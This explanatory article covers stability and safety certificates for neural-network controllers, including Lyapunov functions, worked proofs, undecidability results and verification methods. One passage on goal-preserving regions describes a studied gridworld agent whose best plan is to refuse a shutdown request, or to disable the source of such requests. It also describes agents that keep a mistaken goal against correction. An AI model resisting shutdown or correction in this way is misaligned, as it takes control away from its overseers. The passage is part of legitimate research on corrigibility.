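# Certifying that a neural policy stays within its intended region of behaviour

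## What is being certified, and about which state

Stability certification is the part of control theory concerned with proving, before a machine runs, that the machine will stay within some set of conditions and usually that it will settle at a chosen one. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published its central method in 1892. It has most recently been applied to neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (the weights) that are tuned by training. In *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) date the first proposal for combining the two fields to 1994 and one of the first practical implementations to 2018.

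A network that steers a machine well in every trial may still fail from some starting point that nobody tried, and reading the weights does not reveal which. A certificate addresses this problem with a function whose checked properties imply a guarantee about every trajectory from a set of states. AI safety researchers have a related worry that an agent of any kind may leave the conditions under which it does what its designers intended. Whether control engineers' proofs help with that worry depends on exactly what they cover, and the vocabulary for describing this is easiest to learn on a small machine.

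### A pole on a cart

A motor pushes a cart left or right along a straight track to balance a pole hinged to it at the bottom. The state at any instant is $x = (p, \dot p, \theta, \dot\theta)$, where $p$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle from vertical, and $\dot p$ and $\dot\theta$ are how fast each changes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) uses this system as a test, with a 1-kilogram cart, a 0.1-kilogram pole 1 metre long, and a motor that can push with at most 30 newtons.

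The policy, $u = \pi(x)$, turns the state into a push. Here it is a neural network with four inputs and one output. The policy and the physics together form the closed loop, $\dot x = f(x, \pi(x))$. With a fixed policy, the starting state determines everything that happens afterwards.

An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop does not leave, $f(x^*, \pi(x^*)) = 0$. For the cart, this means standing at the centre of the track with the pole vertical, nothing moving and the motor idle. The last condition is easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues tested networks that an earlier project had released for a simpler machine, in effect a block sliding without friction, and found that one of them applied a force of 0.37 when the block was at rest on its target. The block would have moved, so the target was not an equilibrium and the guarantee that relied on it was empty.

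The region of attraction, or basin, contains every starting state from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium, $\mathcal{R} = \{x_0 : x(t) \to x^*\}$. For any decent policy, it includes states where the pole leans slightly, but probably not those where the pole is nearly flat and falling fast, because the motor's force is limited. A set $S$ is forward-invariant if the closed loop never leaves it once inside, so $x(0) \in S$ implies $x(t) \in S$ at all later times. This is a weaker requirement than convergence, because the pole can sway forever as long as it stays within $S$.

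Lyapunov's device for proving such things is a function $V$ of the state that behaves like the energy of a machine with friction. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and it only falls:

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) < 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq x^*.$$

The last expression is the rate at which $V$ changes as the closed loop moves, and one can compute it at any state without simulation. This reduces a claim about infinitely long trajectories to an inequality that can be checked at each state. Although $V$ resembles energy, it cannot be the ordinary mechanical energy of the cart and pole, because a balanced pole has more potential energy than a fallen one. Researchers therefore have to find another function, and in much recent work they use a second neural network, trained alongside the policy.

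A sublevel set, $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$, is everything inside one contour line of $V$. If $V$ always falls as the state moves, a state inside the contour cannot cross it, so the set is forward-invariant and the state converges to the minimum of $V$. This requires the inequality to hold throughout the set, but computers usually check it only inside a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each state variable. If the contour runs through a wall of the box, the state can leave the box while $V$ is still falling and enter a region where the inequality has not been checked. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, adds the condition that the motion must not point out of the box on any part of a wall that lies inside the contour.

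A barrier function $h$ certifies only that the system stays within a safe set. It is zero or positive on safe states and negative on the rest, and it satisfies $\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \ge -\alpha h(x)$ for some $\alpha > 0$ wherever $h(x) \ge 0$. This condition lets $h$ fall quickly deep inside the safe set, only slowly near the border, and not at all on the border. If the pole must never lean more than 12 degrees, $h = 12^2 - \theta^2$ fails, because a pole at 12 degrees that is still tipping outward will pass the limit whatever the motor does at that instant. A working $h$ must also depend on how fast the pole is tipping, and must exclude fast tipping at smaller angles than slow tipping. (Dawson and colleagues, among others, reverse the sign and make $h$ negative on the safe side.) Every Lyapunov function $V$ also gives barrier functions of the form $h = c - V$, but a barrier function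 does not show that the cart ever comes to rest.

### Proof over all states, test on some

A proof covers every state in the set, including those that lie between the states checked by a test. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much proof and testing can differ. They checked each policy and its Lyapunov function in three ways: by running trajectories from randomly sampled starting states, by using gradients to search for a state that violates the Lyapunov condition, and, most strictly, by formal verification over the whole region.

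Their training has two stages, and the second feeds violating states back in as training data. In one comparison, they left out the second stage. On the cart and pole, every run then passed the check on sampled trajectories, but none passed the search or the formal proof. With the second stage included, every run passed all three checks.

A violation is a state at which $V$ fails to fall. It breaks the proof, but the pole may well recover from there, so a violation does not show that a half-trained policy drops the pole. The proof also remained incomplete for the team's hardest system, a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables. More than a million sampled trajectories all converged, but longer searches often still found violations.

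A verifier can therefore prove the inequality, produce a counterexample, or run out of time and report "unknown". Searching for failures, which the field calls falsification, is much easier than verification. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the two differ by a single logical negation, but that falsification needs to find only one bad starting state, so its search need not be exhaustive. If the search finds nothing, failures may still exist.

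### What may disturb the system

Every guarantee allows for some upsets and not for others.

| What departs from the plan | On the cart | In the notation |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Somebody tilts the pole before letting go | $x(0) \neq x^*$ |
| An outside push at every step | Gusts of wind | $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t), w_t)$, with a bound on $w_t$ |
| The sensors | The measured lean is half a degree off | the policy receives $x + e$ instead of $x$ |
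| The model | The real pole is heavier than the one in the equations | the true $f$ differs from the $f$ in the proof |
| The agent itself | A memory fault alters a weight | $\pi$ becomes $\pi'$ |

The plain Lyapunov argument covers only one case in the table, a displaced start. Repeated pushes, or disturbances, require an allowance in the inequality. Suppose $V$ loses at least a tenth of its value at each control step and a push can add at most 0.05. Once $V$ is at or below 0.5, it stays there, because a tenth of 0.5 is 0.05, the most a push can add. The disturbance condition in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses this arithmetic. The guarantee is weaker than the one for a displaced start, because under repeated pushes the pole stays near upright but need not settle.

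Dawson and colleagues describe a similar fix for sensor error. If the designer knows how large the error can be, a stricter version of the barrier condition still guarantees safety, though a function that meets it is harder to find. Model error varies more, from manageable cases, such as a pole whose mass lies between two known values, to the hardest case in their account, where the designer knows neither the form of the error nor its size.

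Changes in the agent, whether by accident or attack, are a different kind of problem because the proofs so far take $\pi$ as given. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) recounts earlier work in which an attacker who knew nothing about a network flipped bits in its memory and cut its accuracy by up to 99 per cent. The paper also mentions a method that computes a region around the trained weights within which a network keeps its accuracy. This is a certified region in the space of weights, but it protects accuracy rather than the course of a trajectory. A language-model agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because it can depend on the context, which is the text currently before the model, or on notes the agent has stored for later use.

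Some controllers change their own weights on purpose, and existing theory partly covers them. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh, 2025) studies a spacecraft that turns using four reaction wheels, any of which may lose power. A fixed rule adjusts one layer of the network during flight. The stability analysis tracks both the spacecraft's distance from its desired trajectory and the adjustable weights' distance from an ideal setting, which is assumed to exist. It shows that the tracking error eventually falls within a bound and stays there. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) obtains a probabilistic bound of the same type for a rule that also changes the weights partly at random. The certified state can therefore include weights. In the spacecraft's case, however, the desired trajectory comes from outside, and adjusting the weights cannot change it.

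### Two readings of "goal-preserving region"

A goal-preserving region is the set of states of agent and environment from which the agent's behaviour continues to serve the intended goal. This resembles a region of attraction, but whether it is one depends on what counts as part of the state.

In the fixed-policy reading, the state is physical and the policy does not change. The designer translates the intended goal into a target state or a safe set. For example, "keep the pole up" becomes a target state $x^*$. The goal-preserving region is the region of attraction or some forward-invariant set. The goal cannot change under this reading because it is not one of the state variables.

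In the goal-as-state reading, the state also includes whatever inside the agent fixes its objective. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, writes this as $\mathcal{S} = \mathcal{G} \times \mathcal{S}_{env}$, so a full state pairs the agent's current goal with everything else. A goal here is a reward function together with a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. One step can now change the goal as well as the surroundings, so an agent that plans ahead has to account for the goal it will have afterwards. Hudson's example is a simulated agent on a grid whose way to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. Without any intervention, the best plan for the original goal is to walk straight on and refuse the request. If refusal is forbidden, the best plan is to detour to a button that stops such requests from arriving.

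This kind of stability protects whatever goal the agent has. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current goal. Such an agent would leave its goal alone, even if training had instilled the wrong one. Hudson therefore looks for goals that let the designers change them. A region defined by the intended goal might then have to include states in which the agent's goal is slightly off but open to correction, and exclude states in which a wrong goal is stable, a complication that doesn't arise for the cart.

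A few papers give equations of motion for goals directly. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) models a group of agents whose goals are points in a space. Control pulls each goal toward a target with strength $\gamma$, while competition for resources shifts weight toward the goals that bring in more resources. The target is a locally stable equilibrium exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold set by that competition. The result applies to the paper's postulated equations, not to a trained network, and local stability does not establish how far from the target the goals can start and still converge to it.

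Almost all existing certificates belong to the fixed-policy reading. Manganaris and colleagues observe that certificate functions typically establish only that a system stays in a set or converges to a point or a trajectory. Other formal methods can express more complex requirements. One of their examples still specifies only where an office robot is and when: it must visit two rooms repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while that room is busy, and eventually reach the break room.

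How much these proofs can offer for more capable agents depends on three questions. The first is how large a system anyone can certify. The cart has four state variables and equations that fit on two lines, whereas a language-model agent has no short list of state variables and no known equations. The second is how much the certificates leave out. A valid Lyapunov function identifies a set inside the region of attraction. The system also behaves well in the rest of that region, but without proof, and this unproven remainder is the certificate's conservatism. The third is what a certificate implies about the goal. Manganaris and colleagues mention the requirement that a robot "always periodically return to the charging station". A robot can meet this requirement by never leaving the station, and a proof that it meets the requirement would still be sound. Learned policies can fail less visibly,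 by staying competent in new conditions while pursuing some other goal (goal misgeneralization). A certificate about physical states will expose this only if the designer thought to choose a certified set that distinguishes the intended goal from the other one.

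## What the stability theorems prove

The cart and pole have too many variables to solve by hand. One state variable is enough to show what the stability theorems prove, given a suitable plant, which is control engineers' word for the system a policy acts on. This one obeys $\dot x = x^3 + u$. Left alone, any displacement from zero grows, and a large one grows explosively. The policy $u = -x$ pushes back in proportion to the displacement. It is a straight line rather than a neural network, but the theorems apply to both alike. The closed loop is

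$$\dot x = x^3 - x.$$

The system has equilibria at 0, 1 and −1. Between −1 and 1, the policy's push outweighs the cubic term and the state returns to zero. Outside that interval, the cubic term is larger and the state diverges to infinity in finite time (0.14 time units from $x = 2$). The region of attraction of zero is therefore exactly $|x| < 1$, so we can check how much of it any given certificate covers.

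### Lyapunov's theorem, step by step

Suppose a function $V$ with a continuous gradient meets Lyapunov's conditions on a region $D$ around the equilibrium $x^*$. Let $\dot V = \nabla V \cdot f$ be its rate of change. Let $c$ be low enough that the sublevel set $\Omega_c = \{x : V(x) \le c\}$ is bounded and lies strictly inside $D$. By Lyapunov's theorem, $\Omega_c$ is forward-invariant and every trajectory that starts in it converges to $x^*$. The proof has four steps.

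1. No trajectory leaves $\Omega_c$. On its way out it would pass through states just beyond the contour $V = c$. Those states still belong to $D$, and $V$ exceeds $c$ there, so $V$ would have risen in a region where it only falls.
2. Along the trajectory, $V$ levels off at some limit $L \ge 0$, because it keeps falling and cannot go below zero.
3. The limit is zero. If $L$ were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in the shell $L \le V \le c$, which is closed and bounded and does not contain $x^*$. A continuous function on such a set has a largest value, so $\dot V$ would be at most $-m$ throughout the shell, for some $m > 0$. Soon after time $V(x(0))/m$, $V$ would be negative, which is impossible.
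4. The state follows $V$. Draw a ball around $x^*$, as small as you like. On the part of $\Omega_c$ outside the ball, $V$ has a positive minimum. Once $V$ has dropped below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball.

For the example, $V = x^2$ gives $\dot V = 2x(x^3 - x) = -2x^2 + 2x^4$, which is negative whenever $0 < |x| < 1$, so any $c$ below 1 works. Choosing $c = 0.81$ certifies $|x| \le 0.9$, and as $c$ approaches 1, the certified region approaches the true region.

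Most policies run on a computer and act at intervals, so the closed loop is a map, $x_{t+1} = g(x_t)$. The usual condition is then

$$V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S,$$

where $S$ is a forward-invariant set and $\kappa$, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of $V$ that has to go at each step. A code example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses $\kappa = 0.1$. The proof is shorter here. Because the trajectory stays in $S$, the inequality applies again at every step, so $V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $V$ drops below one per cent of its starting value within 44 steps, and the state follows $V$ to the equilibrium as before.

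A sublevel set of $V$ can serve as $S$, since the next state has a lower $V$ and so stays below the same level. But the next state must also be in the region where someone has checked the inequality. A discrete trajectory can jump out of the checked region without crossing its edge, which a continuous trajectory can't do.

### When a trajectory outruns the check

The requirement that $\Omega_c$ lie inside $D$ stops a trajectory from slipping out through a wall of the checked box. To produce such an escape, let a second variable $y$ act on the plant, a push that dies away by itself:

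$$\dot x = x^3 - x + 4y, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

The function $V = x^2 + 25y^2$ has rate of change $-2x^2(1-x^2) + 8xy - 50y^2$, which is negative throughout the box $|x| \le 0.9$, $|y| \le 1$ except at the origin. A trajectory that starts at $x = 0$, $y = 1$ still leaves the box. The push drives $x$ past 0.9 after about 0.28 time units, while $V$ falls from 25 to about 15, and $x$ then continues past 1 and off to infinity.

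The theorem does not cover this starting point, because the contour $V = 25$ reaches $x = \pm 5$, far outside the box. Only sublevel sets for levels below 0.81 fit inside the box, and these certify initial pushes smaller than 0.18. Li and colleagues guard against this problem by assuming a forward-invariant set in their statement of Lyapunov's theorem.

Requiring $V$ to decrease everywhere in a box is too strict. For the one-variable plant, a check of $V = x^2$ on the box $|x| \le 1.2$ fails because $V$ increases beyond $|x| = 1$, even though $V$ is a valid certificate for the smaller region $|x| \le 0.9$. The tutorial therefore requires $V$ to decrease only at states inside the sublevel set.

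### The price of a guaranteed speed

Plain decrease gives no speed of convergence, and a state that starts near $|x| = 1$ barely moves at first. An engineer who wants a rate can demand $\dot V \le -\kappa V$, the continuous counterpart of the discrete condition, which makes $V$ shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\kappa t}$. With $V = x^2$ and $\kappa = 1$ this becomes

$$-2x^2 + 2x^4 \le -x^2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x^2 \le \tfrac12,$$

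and the certified region is $|x| \le 0.707$. States between 0.707 and 1 still converge to zero, so the certificate leaves out 29 per cent of the true region. For other rates the condition is $x^2 \le 1 - \kappa/2$. A modest $\kappa = 0.1$ costs little ($|x| \le 0.975$), while $\kappa = 2$ leaves only the equilibrium itself.

Using $V = x^2/(1-x^2)$ instead removes the loss entirely. This function satisfies $\dot V = -2V$ at every state in the region, so it certifies everything up to $|x| = 1$ even with $\kappa = 2$. The conservatism came from using a function poorly suited to the required decay rate, not from the plant being slow near the edge. A failed check alone does not show whether the function or the plant caused the failure.

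A badly shaped $V$ misses more of the region of attraction as the number of variables grows. For twelve of these plants, unconnected, the true region of attraction is a twelve-dimensional cube. A natural choice for $V$ is the sum of the squares of the twelve variables, whose sublevel sets are balls. The largest ball that passes with $\kappa = 1$ fills about five millionths of the cube. With no required convergence speed, the largest ball still fills only about one part in 3,000.

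### Converse theorems and the exact boundary

A better $V$ always exists in principle. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, recount how mathematicians established in the mid-1900s that every stable system has some Lyapunov function. Such results go by the name of converse theorems. A common construction adds up a cost over the whole future of a trajectory:

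$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \omega(\phi(t,x))\,dt.$$

Here $\phi(t,x)$ is the state at time $t$ of the trajectory that started at $x$, and $\omega$ is a function chosen in advance that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, such as the squared distance to the equilibrium. As the state moves along the trajectory, the remaining integral decreases at rate $\omega(x)$, so $\dot V = -\omega(x)$, which is negative away from the equilibrium, as required.

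Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* that, under conditions on $\omega$, this integral is finite exactly on the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts outside the region never comes close to the equilibrium, so the cost stays above some positive constant and the integral diverges. For $\dot x = x^3 - x$ with $\omega = x^2$, they obtain $V = -\tfrac12 \ln(1-x^2)$, which is 0.83 at $x = 0.9$ and 1.96 at $x = 0.99$, and grows without limit towards the boundary at $x = 1$.

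The choice of $\omega$ needs some care. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of $\dot x = -x^3$, which converges to zero from every starting point, but so slowly that the integral of $x^2$ along the trajectory diverges unless the system starts at zero. Integrating $|x|^{5/2}$ instead gives a usable $V = 2\sqrt{|x|}$.

The larger difficulty is that the construction takes the trajectories as known, and anyone who knew them all would not need $V$. Nor does any finite level of $V$ mark the boundary. In the example, $V \le c$ means $|x| \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-2c}}$, which falls short of 1 for every $c$. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution does mark it:

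$$\nabla W(x) \cdot f(x) = -\Psi(x)\,\bigl(1 - W(x)\bigr).$$

The left side is the rate at which $W$ changes along trajectories of the closed loop $\dot x = f(x)$. The analyst chooses $\Psi$, which must be zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and must not approach zero anywhere else. The unknown $W$ must be zero at the equilibrium, lie strictly between 0 and 1 at all other states of the region, and approach 1 at the region's boundary. If such a $W$ exists on an open set around the equilibrium, that set is exactly the region of attraction. The factor $1 - W$ lets the rate of decrease shrink to zero towards the boundary, where trajectories no longer converge to the equilibrium.

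The formula $W = 1 - e^{-\alpha V}$, with any $\alpha > 0$, turns the integral $V$ into a solution of Zubov's equation. For the plant it gives $W = 1 - (1-x^2)^{\alpha/2}$, which is $x^2$ when $\alpha = 2$. The first guess at a Lyapunov function was therefore already a solution, with $\Psi = 2x^2$, since its derivative along trajectories is $-2x^2 + 2x^4 = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$. That guess was lucky, because for most systems nobody can write the solution down. Methods that train a neural network to approximate $W$ still need a verifier to check the result.

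### Stable systems without a simple certificate

Converse theorems promise some $V$, though not one of a form that a computer can search through. The most popular search before neural networks looked for polynomials. For a linear system this always works, because a stable one has a quadratic Lyapunov function. Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), shows that it can fail at the very next step up. The known example is

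$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

The Lyapunov function $V = \ln(1+x^2) + y^2$ shows that every trajectory converges to the origin. With $q = x^2/(1+x^2)$, its derivative along trajectories is $\dot V = -2(y^2 - qy + q)$, which is negative away from the origin because $q$ lies between 0 and 1. No polynomial of any degree is a global Lyapunov function for this system.

The explicit solution, $x(t) = x_0 e^{-t} e^{y_0(1-e^{-t})}$ and $y(t) = y_0 e^{-t}$, shows why. A trajectory that starts at $(k, k)$ reaches $(e^{k-1}, 1)$ at time $\ln k$. From $(11, 11)$, it reaches about $x = 22{,}000$ before turning back. Any Lyapunov function must be lower at the far point than at the start. But a polynomial grows like a power of $k$ at the start and exponentially in $k$ at the far point, so for large $k$ it is higher at the far point. (If the polynomial is constant along the line $y = 1$, starting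 at $(k, ak)$ with another $a$ gives the same contradiction.) Ahmadi and El Khadir extended the result to ratios of polynomials in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018).

For a certificate on a bounded region this is less alarming than it sounds, since the trouble arises far from the origin and the same system has a quadratic Lyapunov function close to it. Other systems offer no such refuge. In *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018), Ahmadi and El Khadir constructed a stable two-variable system of degree seven that has no analytic Lyapunov function on any neighbourhood of the origin, however small. (An analytic function is one that equals its own power series near each point.)

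Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to find a simpler case, and with it disproved a conjecture of Ahmadi and Parrilo. Their system is homogeneous, which means that all its terms have the same degree, here three. In polar coordinates it reads

$$\dot r = r^3(-1 + 5\cos 2\theta), \qquad \dot\theta = r^2.$$

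The state circles the origin, moving outward at some angles and inward at others, but inward on average. A Lyapunov function must depend on the angle to offset these swings. The function $V = r^2 e^{-5\sin 2\theta}$ does this, with $\dot V = -2r^2 V$, and so does an explicit ratio of polynomials. The proof shows that no polynomial, whatever its degree, can offset enough of the swings.

The example also applies to neural certificates, because a network built from analytic functions such as tanh is itself analytic. No such network can satisfy the strict Lyapunov conditions all the way down to this equilibrium. Li and colleagues exclude a small set around the target from their check anyway, because their trained $V$ is not exactly zero there.

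### Can an algorithm decide stability?

In 1976 the mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide, from the coefficients of a polynomial system, whether its equilibrium is stable. Ahmadi and Parrilo showed that this problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the input. They translated a standard hard logic puzzle into a polynomial $Q$ of degree four that is positive away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution. In the system $\dot x = -\nabla Q(x)$, the state always moves in the direction of steepest descent on $Q$. It converges to the origin from every starting point exactly when $Q$ is positive away from the origin, so an algorithm that decides stability would also solve the puzzle. It is also strongly NP-hard to decide whether a given ball lies inside the region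 of attraction or whether the ball is forward-invariant, which are the questions a certificate is supposed to answer.

Two results from 2026 rule out even slow algorithms for deciding stability. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) concerns Lyapunov stability, which means that trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium stay close, whether or not they converge. For one fixed simple computer and each input $n$, Korda constructs a polynomial system that simulates the computer's run on $n$. The simulation has a step limit. Whenever it reaches the limit, it restarts with a higher one and moves the state outward by some factor. If the computer halts on $n$, the restarts stop and the total growth is bounded. If it never halts, the restarts continue forever and the origin is unstable. An algorithm that decides stability would therefore solve the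 halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

*Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) proves the corresponding result for asymptotic stability, which also requires convergence. Both papers come with computer-checked proofs of their main theorems.

For homogeneous systems, an algorithm can confirm asymptotic stability whenever it holds, but none can always detect its absence. Every asymptotically stable homogeneous system has a Lyapunov function built from a ratio of polynomials, and an algorithm can decide whether one of a given degree exists. A program that tries higher and higher degrees will therefore halt on every stable system and run forever on every other. No algorithm can compute in advance how high a degree to try, because the program could then stop at that degree and conclude that the system is not stable.

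Neural policies bring the same difficulty to far simpler plants. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, builds on an older theorem by Blondel and colleagues about the system $x_{t+1} = \mathrm{sat}(Ax_t)$, where $A$ is a matrix of rational numbers and sat cuts each coordinate off at −1 and 1. No algorithm can decide from $A$ whether the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Now let ReLU$(v)$ be $v$ when $v$ is positive and zero otherwise, the most common building block of neural networks. Then

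$$\mathrm{sat}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v-1) - 1,$$

so a network with one hidden layer reproduces the system exactly. Confining the question to a bounded region does not help, because every trajectory enters the box between −1 and 1 after one step and never leaves it. Löfberg's own result carries the problem over to model predictive control, a widely used industrial method in which the controller solves a short planning problem at every step. It stays undecidable even when the plan looks only one step ahead.

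Korda showed in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) that stability is undecidable for linear plants with ReLU policies. But the paper also shows that, under a technical assumption, a polynomial plant that converges exponentially fast under a neural policy has a polynomial Lyapunov function on closed and bounded sets.

| System | Question | Status | Source |
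|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Asymptotic stability | Decidable in polynomial time | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Polynomial, any degree | Local exponential stability | Decidable in polynomial time | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Polynomial, degree 3, any number of variables | Asymptotic stability; whether a ball is invariant or inside the region of attraction | Strongly NP-hard | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Homogeneous, 2 variables | All common notions of stability | Decidable | Korda |
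| Homogeneous, 5 variables, one large odd degree | Lyapunov stability | Undecidable | Korda |
| Homogeneous, each odd degree from 3, any sufficiently large number of variables | Global asymptotic stability | Undecidable, but a search finds every stable case | Shevchenko and colleagues |
| Polynomial, each degree from 3, any sufficiently large number of variables | Local or global asymptotic stability | Undecidable | Shevchenko and colleagues |
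| Continuous and piecewise linear, discrete time, 3 variables | Global asymptotic stability | Undecidable | Löfberg |

Shevchenko and colleagues describe the threshold for "sufficiently large" as very large but do not compute it. The homogeneous case with three variables and degree three is open. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) proves that the general problem remains undecidable even when a small numerical error is tolerated, as long as the variables are unbounded.

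All of these results concern methods that must answer correctly for every system in a class. They show that no procedure can take an arbitrary policy and always return either a certificate or a refutation. Proofs for particular policies are still possible, and many exist.

### What the theorems take as given

A proof about $\dot x = x^3 - x$ applies only to that equation. Suppose the cubic term of the real plant is twice as strong, so that $\dot x = 2x^3 - x$. The region of attraction shrinks to $|x| < 0.707$, and a state that starts at 0.8 diverges, even though the certificate for $|x| \le 0.9$ is valid for the original equation. With the more cautious certificate, $\kappa = 1$, every state strictly inside the certified region still returns to zero, because the margin required for speed happens to be large enough to cover the stronger cubic term. This is a reason to accept some conservatism,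 and versions of the theorem that allow for disturbances build in a margin deliberately.

The original proof also assumes a particular policy. If a fault halves the policy's strength, to $u = -x/2$, the region again shrinks to $|x| < 0.707$, and the proof does not account for this change.

The target is a different kind of assumption, because the machine still behaves exactly as the mathematics predicts when the target is wrong. If the designer wants the state to settle at zero but enters 0.3 as the target, the policy becomes $u = 0.273 - x$. The closed loop then settles at 0.3, and $V = (x - 0.3)^2$ soundly certifies this for every starting state between −0.21 and 0.81. Lyapunov's conditions reflect what the designer wanted only through the point where $V$ is zero.

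In robotics, the equilibrium may come from data. In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) train a network to reproduce motions that a person has demonstrated, along with a Lyapunov function for convergence to a goal. They assume that the demonstrations end at the equilibrium. If a person guiding the arm to a shelf stopped two centimetres short, a valid certificate would establish convergence to the point where they stopped.

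## How a computer checks a certificate for a neural network

For $\dot x = x^3 - x$, we can find where $V = x^2$ decreases with one line of algebra. When the policy and the Lyapunov function are both neural networks, the inequality for this decrease can contain thousands of terms, too many to check by hand, so a computer has to prove that it holds for infinitely many states.

### Why samples do not settle it

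Checking a condition at sampled states leaves the states between them unchecked. The samples prove that the condition holds everywhere only when combined with a bound on how fast the function can change. Suppose a quantity that must stay positive is at least 0.1 at every point of a grid with spacing 0.02, and its slope never exceeds 5 in magnitude. Every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, so the quantity can drop by at most 0.05 from its value there and is at least 0.05 everywhere.

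The grid soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added, since ten values for each of twelve variables make a trillion points. Near the equilibrium no grid is fine enough, because the rate at which $V$ falls shrinks to zero there and leaves no margin. Random samples also tend to fall outside the region of attraction. On the cart and pole, the final region in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) filled less than 1 per cent of the training box, so nearly all random samples from that box would miss it.

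Verifiers therefore reason about whole sets of states at once.

### Sums of squares

A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative. Sum-of-squares programming searches for such an expression by solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem for which good solvers exist. For $V = x^2$ on the region $|x| \le 0.9$, the result could be

$$-\dot V = 2x^2 - 2x^4 = 0.38x^2 + 2x^2\,(0.81 - x^2).$$

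This identity is a complete proof because $0.38x^2$ and $2x^2$ are squares and $0.81 - x^2$ is zero or positive throughout the region. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out.

A ReLU network is not a polynomial, but polynomial conditions can describe it. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, write a neuron with input $v$ and output $y$ as

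$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y\,(y - v) = 0.$$

Only $y$ = ReLU$(v)$ meets all three conditions. No such exact description exists for tanh, another common activation function. The usual substitute permits every $y$ that lies between 0 and $v$ and between −1 and 1. The check then requires $V$ to decrease for every permitted output, including ones the network never produces, so a valid certificate can fail. Detailleur and colleagues avoid this problem by designing new activation functions that behave much like tanh but have exact polynomial descriptions.

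The method needs a polynomial plant, and every neuron adds variables to the optimization problem. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even if the network has only one neuron.

### Switches and solvers

Mixed-integer programming treats each ReLU as a switch. If the input $v$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the program introduces a variable $z$ that can only be 0 or 1 and requires

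$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le uz, \qquad y \le v - l(1 - z).$$

Setting $z = 1$ forces $y = v$, and $z = 0$ forces $y = 0$. Once every switch has a value, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. Ten neurons allow 1,024 settings, although a solver can usually rule out many in groups. The plant also has to be piecewise linear, a limitation that Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. For a pendulum, somebody must first replace the sine in the equation with line segments.

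Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers accept a wider range of formulas. Such a solver takes a logical formula about real numbers and looks for values that make it true. To check a certificate, we give it a formula describing a counterexample, such as "$x$ is in the region and $V$ does not fall at $x$". The answer "sat" means that a counterexample exists, while "unsat" means that none does, which proves the inequality.

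Solvers such as Z3 give exact answers for polynomials. For tanh or cosine, researchers often use dReal, which allows a small tolerance $\delta$. If dReal returns "unsat", that still proves that no counterexample exists. Its other answer, "delta-sat", means only that a counterexample exists once the conditions are loosened by $\delta$, so the original inequality may be true or false.

The distinction matters most near the equilibrium. In the earlier example with $V = x^2$, $V$ falls at every state with $0.01 \le |x| \le 0.9$. If dReal searches that range for a state where $V$ does not fall, with $\delta = 0.001$, it may still return delta-sat even though the certificate is valid, because at $x = 0.01$ $V$ falls at a rate of only 0.0002, which is within the tolerance. If the search starts at $|x| = 0.03$ instead, $V$ falls at a rate of at least 0.0018 and dReal must return unsat.

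### Bounding a network with straight lines

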